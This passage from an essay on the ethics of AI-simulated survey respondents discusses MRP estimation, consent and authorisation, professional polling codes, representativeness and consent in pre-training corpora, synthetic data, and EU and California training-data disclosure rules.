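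The last reply is that human methods also misrepresent people. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that traditional focus groups left out the poor and the rich and included too many white, middle-class and educated people. Human proxies are also common. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows a parent, guardian or other proxy to provide information for people who can't consent directly. Proxies can be very wrong, as the example of autism shows.

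I think this reply works against anyone who holds simulators to a standard that no human method meets, but it works less well against the second objection. Other people can question a carer or blame them for what they said, and an elected representative can lose the next election. A simulator's operator could accept similar responsibilities, but few such arrangements exist. Someone who can't communicate at all can't appoint or dismiss anybody, so the accuracy of their stand-in matters more, and a simulator demonstrably better than relatives at predicting that person's wishes would deserve consideration.

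### Estimating a small group without imitating it

Statisticians already estimate the opinions of people they have barely surveyed, and hardly anyone accuses them of speaking for others. The standard method is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). The researcher fits a model to a survey and estimates an answer for every combination of traits, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree in one region. These combinations are called cells. The estimate for a group *g* is then the average over its cells, weighted by their numbers in the census:

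estimate for *g* = Σ *N*(*c*) *θ*(*c*) / Σ *N*(*c*), summed over the cells *c* in *g*,

where *N*(*c*) is the number of people in a cell and *θ*(*c*) is its estimated support.

The multilevel part is a form of the partial pooling that Kim compared with simulated samples. In a simple version with one group, the estimate is *w* times the average answer of the group's own respondents plus 1 − *w* times the prediction from the pattern across other groups. The weight is

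*w* = *n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²),

where *n* is the number of respondents from the group, *σ*² is the variance of individual answers and *τ*² is the variance of groups around the prediction.

Suppose the pattern predicts 50% support among deaf people, but 70% of the deaf respondents are in favour. If groups typically differ from the prediction by 10 points, *σ*²/*τ*² is about 0.25/0.01 = 25. With 20 deaf respondents, *w* is 0.44 and the estimate is 59%. With 200 respondents, the estimate is 68%. With no deaf respondents, the estimate stays at 50%, and the researcher can report that it could easily be wrong by 10 points or more.

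MRP does not protect a group from being misjudged. If no deaf person takes part, it still produces a figure for deaf people. It also gives everyone in a cell the same estimated support, so it shows no differences between individuals within that cell. But each deaf person who answers moves the MRP estimate towards what deaf people say, while a persona's answers stay the same unless someone adjusts the simulator. Rothschild and colleagues emphasise that MRP's assumptions are explicit, whereas a prompted model may extrapolate from human data in ways nobody can inspect. They say this risk grows when simulated answers fill in groups that are sparse in the human data or missing from it, and is most serious when simulated answers replace human ones altogether.

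Whereas MRP produces a percentage and an interval, a persona produces sentences that begin with "As a deaf mother, I", which readers can easily mistake for testimony. A persona will also answer any question, including those on which there are no data.

But a researcher can remove most of these differences by adding a language model's estimate to an MRP model as one more predictor, much as Kim did, and publishing the interval. Apart from concerns about the training text, I can't see an ethical difference between that and ordinary MRP. The second objection would also apply in full to an MRP estimate if officials used it to avoid meeting the people concerned.

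### A council replaces a hearing

Suppose a council plans to remove the kerbs from a shopping street so that pedestrians and cars share one level surface. Sixty blind residents use the street, and many rely on the kerb to find their way with a cane. The council normally holds a hearing before such a change, but this time it runs a perfectly accurate simulation instead, which reproduces everything the 60 would have said, including their replies to one another.

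The council loses no information. It may even gain some, because perhaps only 12 residents would have come to the hearing. A defender could add that the residents get the same decision without giving up an evening.

Suppose the simulated residents accept a compromise, a raised strip along one side of the street. If real residents had accepted it at a hearing, they could hold the council to that agreement, and the council could remind them of it. The simulated acceptance binds nobody, so if residents protest once the strip is built, the council can't reply that they agreed to it. It can only say it correctly predicted that they would have agreed.

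The same distinction applies in medicine. A surgeon must ask a patient who is awake for consent to an operation, even if the surgeon already knows the patient would agree. If the patient is unconscious and the operation is urgent, the surgeon can't ask, and so acts on the best estimate of what the patient would want. The distinction also applies to voting. *Generative AI voting* (2026) raises the prospect of AI directly representing people who abstain from a vote. Even a perfect prediction of how these people would have voted is not a vote, and some of them abstained on purpose.

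The residents also have only the council's word that the simulation is accurate. To check it, they would have to say what they think, which was the purpose of the hearing. The council chose the questions as well, so a resident with a complaint about something else, such as the bus stop, cannot put it on the agenda.

The objection depends mostly on whether the residents have authorised the simulation. Suppose the 60 residents are tired of attending 20 consultations a year and agree to let the simulation answer on minor matters, provided they can read and overrule its answers and anyone who wants to can still attend. Most of the objection then disappears, although the simulation is no more accurate than before. Agnew and colleagues allow for this, saying that people may wish to give up their role and that a truly inclusive process would ask them.

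If the council would never have held a hearing anyway, the simulation gives it information it would otherwise have lacked, and the street may be safer as a result. The residents can still complain that nobody consulted them, but the simulation didn't cause that. If the council comes to treat simulations as consultation, though, it could skip a hearing it would otherwise have held.

An accurate simulation can provide information about people, but not their authorisation. The second objection is therefore strong against replacing a hearing or a design workshop, but fairly weak against replacing an opinion poll. Poll respondents can refuse to answer, and a group could boycott a poll it distrusts, but they never had the power to approve or block a decision.

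### What political parties may do with simulated voters

Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, apply a similar distinction to political parties. In their view, simulated focus groups can inform a party about what to test but can't authorise what it does. They first ask what a focus group is for. If the party wants to see how voters form and negotiate their views in conversation, they require real people in every case, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority viewpoints. If the party only wants to compare messages, the requirements depend on the cost of being wrong:

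| Use | Minimum basis |
|---|---|
| Comparing messages, for internal learning only | Invented personas, or simulated voters built from data |
| Comparing messages, for limited and reversible decisions | Simulated voters built from data, preferably calibrated with real people |
| Comparing messages before paid advertising or targeting | Calibration with real people, then live testing before release |
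| Learning how voters form their views together | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |

Novelli and colleagues base these rules on an argument about known failures and acceptable risks. They illustrate the rules with an invented campaign but don't test whether parties that follow them make better decisions. The rules at the top of the table may also be too permissive for underrepresented groups, because a message may never reach real members of a minority if poorly simulated members reject it first.

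Novelli and colleagues warn that factions within a party could commission simulations until one supports their position, which is much harder with focus groups because they take weeks to arrange. They therefore want separate teams to commission and interpret each simulation, and outside auditors to check high-stakes uses. They also worry that strategists who always take the faster option will lose the skill of listening to voters, though a party that never did voter research might gain from having any evidence at all. A party that can question a simulated minority whenever it likes also has less reason to visit the neighbourhood where the real group lives.

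They would rule out three uses however well the simulation works: designing attacks by simulating another party's voters, testing messages meant to keep targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. The last two are wrong whatever tools a party uses. An absolute ban on the first is harder to justify, since parties already study their opponents' supporters with ordinary polls, and truthful attacks are a normal part of campaigning.

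In the interview with Karpas, Stromer-Galley is concerned about the public as a whole. Politicians influence which issues people think about. If politicians learn public opinion from a simulation and repeat it to the public, people may come to believe that others hold those opinions. A small group has few ways to correct a false picture of its views, because most voters will never meet enough of its members to notice the error.

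### The rules of professional bodies

AAPOR's members amended its code in June 2026. Under the new version, participants in opinion research are human beings, and AI-generated answers don't count as participants. Researchers must identify such cases as AI-generated and should not use words like "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. In a summary of the proposed changes, AAPOR (2026) said the main reasons for them were rapid changes in data collection and the growing use of AI. It also dropped the fixed five-year cycle for reviewing the code.

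The rule on names responds to a real practice. 50+1 describes a 2026 "poll" release that explained only at the bottom that the company Aaru had questioned artificial agents instead of people. AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow its code, but it is a membership association, so companies that don't belong can ignore the rule.

Researchers who publish results must also state what they used AI for, how people checked its output, and how many human responses they collected. If a sample mixes people and simulated respondents, they must make that clear when they describe it. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the list for its Transparency Initiative, likewise requires researchers to describe how they generated any simulated responses.

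The code's disclosure rules leave a gap that matters for small groups. Researchers must disclose the number of human responses from each sampling source when they publish results, but they only have to disclose the number of people behind each subgroup estimate within 30 days of a request. They could therefore report combining 1,000 people with 500 simulated respondents without immediately disclosing that every deaf respondent was simulated. Kutzner and colleagues want every such study to document how it constructed its personas and state what it claims about subgroups, which would narrow the gap. The simplest remedy would be to print the number of real respondents from each group next to that group's result, even when the number is zero.

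Disclosure also helps a study's readers more than the people being simulated. A correctly labelled simulation of deaf people would satisfy these rules even if no deaf person had seen it. Kapania and colleagues suggest asking members of the simulated community to comment on the findings, but warn that reading false versions of their own experience could tire or distress them.

Research ethics boards don't fill this gap either. The federal rules that American boards apply protect human subjects, defined as living individuals about whom a researcher obtains information through contact with them or from identifiable private records. A study that questions only invented personas has no such subject, so it may not need review. Building a digital twin from someone's interview does involve a human subject, the person interviewed. But in both cases boards mainly protect people who take part in the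 research, which leaves out those whom a simulation has replaced.

Consent rules are beginning to cover the people whose answers go into a simulator. In its *Code in Action*, the Insights Association, an American industry body for market research, advises that participants might not expect their answers to help create simulated respondents. It wants consent forms to mention such uses in plain language, and where older forms don't, it tells researchers to consider carefully whether they should use the data. This guidance covers people who agreed to take part in a study, but most of the text in a pre-training corpus comes from people who were never asked for consent.

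## What is owed in the choice of pre-training data

People who call a pre-training corpus biased may mean that it does not match some population, or that it is unjust. A corpus can have either fault without the other, and correcting one can make the other worse.

### Departure and injustice

Programmers write far more online than plumbers do, so a model trained on online text might overestimate how many people have a favourite text editor, and a sample simulated with it might include too many of them. The corpus doesn't match the population here, but it is hard to name anyone who is wronged by the mismatch.

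A model can match a population and still produce unjust results. Suppose 30% of managers would turn down an applicant because of a history of mental illness, and simulated managers do so at the same rate. If a company then uses the model to screen applicants, and it rejects 30% of people with such a history for that reason, the result is unjust. The way a developer gets the text can also be unjust. Copying the posts of a private HIV support group might bring the corpus closer to the population, but it would still wrong the group's members.

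The two faults often occur together, as with the filter that removed 42% of documents in African American English, but they need different remedies. Deleting hostile text about mental illness, for example, might make the screening tool fairer but the simulated managers less accurate.

*Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) reviews the arguments for and against curating training text. Rogers accepts that a researcher studying prejudice should not delete racist comments, but points out that most developers are building a system to perform a task and may want it to be less prejudiced than its sources. Rogers also discusses a proposal to keep hateful text in the training data and block hateful output when the model writes. The same corpus could then serve both a simulator and an assistant.

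### Which population a corpus should match

Unlike pollsters, who define a population and then sample from it, corpus builders collect pages, and no writer has a known chance of being included. A reviewer of Rogers's paper argued that training sets are now so large that they are "the entire data universe" rather than a sample. Rogers replies that a great deal of speech and writing never enters them, because people have unequal access to technology and because platforms such as Facebook keep much of their content closed. Collecting more of the open web does not add this missing material.

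Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, made a well-known case for curating and documenting training data, building on earlier calls for both. They argue that every stage, from going online to filtering the data, favors people with dominant views. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training text using links from Reddit, where 67% of American users in a 2016 survey were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off the large platforms, and crawlers are less likely to find the blogs where some older people discuss ageism, because few sites link to them.

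Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training text than among the public. They infer this mainly from who takes part online, without counting the views in a corpus and comparing them with a survey. Ceron and colleagues later found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they examined. This suggests caution about inferring a corpus's opinions from its writers' demographics, but it doesn't refute the claim, since a left-right label doesn't measure racism or misogyny.

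The right population also depends on the use. An English corpus could aim to match American adults, everyone who speaks English, or the people who will use the model. Indians would be a tiny part of the first population but a large part of the second. The date matters too. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company crawled pages for that model from about March 2013 to May 2026, and attitudes on some subjects changed a lot in those years. Bender and colleagues warn of "value-lock", in which models keep repeating older attitudes after a social movement has changed people's views.

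No corpus can match all these populations at once, but a simulator doesn't need one that does. Personas can supply the right mix of people, as in Argyle and colleagues' formula, but the corpus must still contain enough text by each group's members for the model to learn how they would answer. Even a corpus with the right proportions could contain too little text by a group that is 0.2% of the population.

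### Four ways to fill a corpus

Corpus builders can take text as they find it, weight it to match population shares, give small groups extra weight, or leave the mix alone and document it. The table shows the expected effects of these choices, which are not experimental findings.

| Choice | Answers under a persona | Default answers, without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Text as found | Weak for groups that write little | Closest to people who write a lot |
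| Shares proportional to population | Still weak for small groups | Closer to the population |
| Extra weight for small groups | Better, if the text comes from new writers | Too close to the small groups |
| Documentation only | Unchanged, but users can look for gaps | Unchanged |

Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, is a current example of training on text as it is found. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes 17 trillion tokens of text in over 1,000 languages, with the amount in each language following its frequency on the web. Including so many languages is unusual, but people who write little online still have little weight in the data. Rogers points out that accepting whatever text is convenient is itself a form of curation.

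Proportional weighting would count some documents more heavily than others. The group in the earlier example makes up 10% of the population but 3.6% of the corpus, so each of its documents would need three times the weight of other documents. This would correct the group's share of the corpus, but its prolific members would still count for more than the rest, and members who write nothing would still be missing.

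Giving small groups extra weight in pre-training data resembles oversampling them in a survey. Suppose, as a simplification, that each writer counts as one respondent and that a builder can include 10,000 writers from a population in which a minority makes up 1%. Proportional shares give 100 minority writers and 9,900 others. On a question that splits each group evenly, the standard errors are then 5 points for the minority and 0.5 for everyone else. With 5,000 writers from each group, both are 0.7 points, so the minority's standard error falls by 4.3 points while the majority's rises by 0.2.

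That gain requires new writers. Repeating the same 100 people's documents 50 times adds no new views and makes the model more likely to memorise what they wrote. Memorisation is a risk even without much repetition. Rogers cites a finding that GPT-2 could reproduce personal contact details that had appeared on only a few pages.

Giving a minority's text extra weight in pre-training also affects uses that involve no persona. Suppose a minority makes up 1% of the population, and 70% of its members and 30% of everyone else support a policy. Overall support is 30.4%, but a model trained on equal amounts of text from each group might estimate 50%. A simulator can avoid this error by using personas in the right proportions. An assistant usually lacks this correction, but it has less need to match average opinion, and more text in a minority's dialect should help it understand those users.

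Bender and colleagues want builders to seek out communities that the web underrepresents, and to collect only as much text as they have the resources to document. Otherwise they build up "documentation debt", where the dataset is too large to document afterwards. In reply to the objection that nobody can choose the correct values for a corpus, Rogers argues that developers can make different choices as long as they document whom the text represents.

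Sampling makes it feasible to check what a very large corpus contains. One person reading 10 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute would need about 57,000 years without a break, but a random sample of 10,000 documents would estimate a group's 1% share to within about 0.2 percentage points. The sample would probably miss a single page that gives someone's home address. Sampling also doesn't solve the harder problem of identifying who wrote a document. An annotator can recognise that a post is in Welsh, but can't tell that a blind person wrote a post about gardening.

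For simulation, the best choice is probably new text written by members of small groups, with its sources documented. But those people may not want to provide it.

### The inclusion dilemma

Training on more text from a group may improve simulations of that group, but collecting the text can expose its members to harms they would otherwise have avoided. Leaving the text out also has a drawback, because the model will then rely on what outsiders have written about the group.

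Honouring opt-outs changes the makeup of a corpus. Schlag (2026), in a presentation on Apertus, reports that doing so removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. If English had been 80% of the text before, it would have been 79.3% after, so the balance between languages would hardly have changed. The balance within a language may change more. Li and colleagues found that editorially independent news outlets have begun to block crawlers, while most government-controlled ones have not. Pollsters face the same problem when people decline to take part, and they report the response rate rather than force anyone to answer.

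An opt-out is also a poor substitute for the writers' consent. It is usually a robots.txt file, in which a website's owner tells crawlers which parts of the site to avoid. The owner of a forum for deaf parents can block or admit a crawler regardless of what the parents want. The Swiss National AI Institute goes further than most by applying opt-outs made by January 2025 to copies of the same sites going back to 2013, but the sites' owners still make the decision.

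Individual consent would not be enough either. If 100 randomly chosen members of a community of 60,000 agree to share their opinions, their answers reveal the community's average to within about 10 points, even if everyone else refuses. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) draws on Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum's warning of a "tyranny of the minority", in which a few people's disclosures reveal information about many others. A political campaign could use such information to serve the community better, or to find the message most likely to keep its members from voting.

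Technical protections mostly protect individuals. When training Apertus, the Swiss institute removed personal details and left about one token in 50 out of the training loss to keep the model from learning long passages word for word. These steps help someone who fears that a chatbot will repeat their post, but the model can still learn what their group thinks, which a simulator is meant to reproduce.

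Payment raises a similar difficulty, because paying by the token would give small communities very little. A community forum with a million tokens would make up one ten-millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus. If the developer set aside $1 billion for writers, the whole forum would share $100. By comparison, Park and colleagues paid each of their interviewees $60. Fair compensation for scarce text would have to reflect what the text adds to the model, or take another form, such as a say in how the developer uses it.

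The movement for Indigenous data sovereignty treats such decisions as collective. Its CARE principles, published by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. On this view, a people may decide whether others collect data about it, and may refuse even when the data is public or the project is meant to help. Unlike individual consent, this approach addresses the case of the 100 volunteers.

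The main difficulty is deciding who speaks for the group. An Indigenous nation may have a council with authority to refuse, though some members may disagree with it. Blind people have associations, but none can make decisions for all of them, and a blind writer who wants to influence AI models has a reasonable complaint if an association keeps their work out of the training data. Collective control is therefore easier to justify for a nation's shared records and stories than for everything its members write.

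If a nation withholds its text from training, respecting that refusal also means not offering simulations of its members. A model without that text would answer from outsiders' accounts and misportray them.

### Filling gaps with synthetic text

Whitney and Norman argue that generating the missing data, which seems to avoid the dilemma, can hide the problem. Their evidence comes from face recognition. One of them had built synthetic test datasets with software that returned mostly white men and women when set to vary race at random. It lacked options for Asian and Middle Eastern people and for Black women. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics contains 100,000 computer-generated people based on 511 scans, of which only 30 were of Black men. Changing the hair, expression and clothing produces many more pictures without increasing the number of Black men scanned. Whitney and Norman call this "diversity-washing",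 meaning a superficial answer to valid criticism of a dataset.

Adding synthetic text can increase a group's apparent share of a corpus while changing the views the corpus attributes to it. Suppose a large corpus has 1,000 documents by members of a group, and 70% of them support a policy. A developer adds 9,000 documents that a model wrote in the group's name, of which 50% support it. The group's apparent share of the corpus rises almost tenfold, but support in its documents falls to 52%. Anyone who checked only the share would think the group was better represented.

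Interviews with developers suggest that this is a practical risk. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 American practitioners and 10 specialists in responsible AI. The practitioners had trouble generating data that depicted underrepresented groups accurately, and they mostly checked it by looking at a few examples. OpenAI reports using synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra in some languages or domains where data is scarce, but doesn't say how much. Synthetic text that teaches grammar or coding doesn't necessarily distort how a model represents people's opinions.

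Whitney and Norman's second concern is consent. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from public photographs and was sued under an Illinois law that requires written consent for biometric data. Synthetic faces don't necessarily remove that risk, because the software that makes them usually depends on real people's faces. The link to those people is also harder to trace. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models they built with deceptively collected data, but this is hard to do when several generations of synthetic data separate a model from the original people.

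They do see a better use for the technique, in which communities create synthetic data about themselves. Deaf writers could compose or approve invented conversations that show how deaf people discuss a subject without exposing any real person. This would address much of the consent and privacy problem. It wouldn't prevent targeting, because more faithful conversations reveal more about the group.

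### Who is responsible

Suppose a housing charity buys simulated answers meant to represent Roma residents, and the answers repeat outsiders' stereotypes. Four parties could have prevented this. The corpus builder could have recorded where its text about Roma came from and what its filters removed. The model developer could have passed on that record and added what only it knows, which is how it weighted the text and what post-training changed. The company selling the simulation could have surveyed some Roma residents and compared the answers. The charity could have asked to see that comparison or spoken to the residents itself.

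The seller bears most of the responsibility for the false answers because it chose the persona and sold the answers as representative of Roma people. Ignorance of the training data is no excuse, because comparing simulated answers with human ones doesn't require access to the corpus. The charity remains responsible for what it does with the answers. Builders and developers can't foresee every persona that someone will sell, but their choices affect every simulator built on the model, and nobody can later recover information they failed to keep. They also have to pass on a community's refusal, or the seller won't know about it.

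### Disclosure law in 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. One aim stated in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

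The summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little this reveals about any group:

| Subject | What the template requires | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages | A description | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of EU languages |
| Demographic make-up of the whole corpus | A description, if readily available, relevant and practicable | No demographic information |
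| Websites the developer crawled | Names of the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Types of site, such as "region-specific portals" |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Three named models and unnamed specialised ones |

A reader can't tell from this whether Maltese makes up a thousandth of the text or a millionth, let alone how much of it deaf people wrote. Fuller answers would help only somewhat. The European Commission chose not to require the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets. The list of domains covers pages the developer crawled itself, so it leaves out text from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl. Most small communities' websites would also fall outside the top 10%.

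Compliance has been patchy. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only four summaries in January, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By the start of enforcement there were 39, but no developer had named the websites it crawled, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and another 46 models apparently lack a required one. The lab gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

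The first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic under California's Training Data Transparency Act were similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). They stayed close to the statute's requirement of a "high-level summary".

The summaries for the two Apertus releases earned an A and a B+ for transparency, but the open data is more useful than the grades. Because the developers use public datasets and publish their filtering code, anyone can draw a random sample of documents and estimate the share in Maltese or from a particular website. Other developers could allow much the same check by publishing the share of tokens in each language and the addresses of 10,000 randomly chosen pages. This still wouldn't identify the blind gardener, though it would reveal part of the mix that the Commission agreed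 to keep secret.
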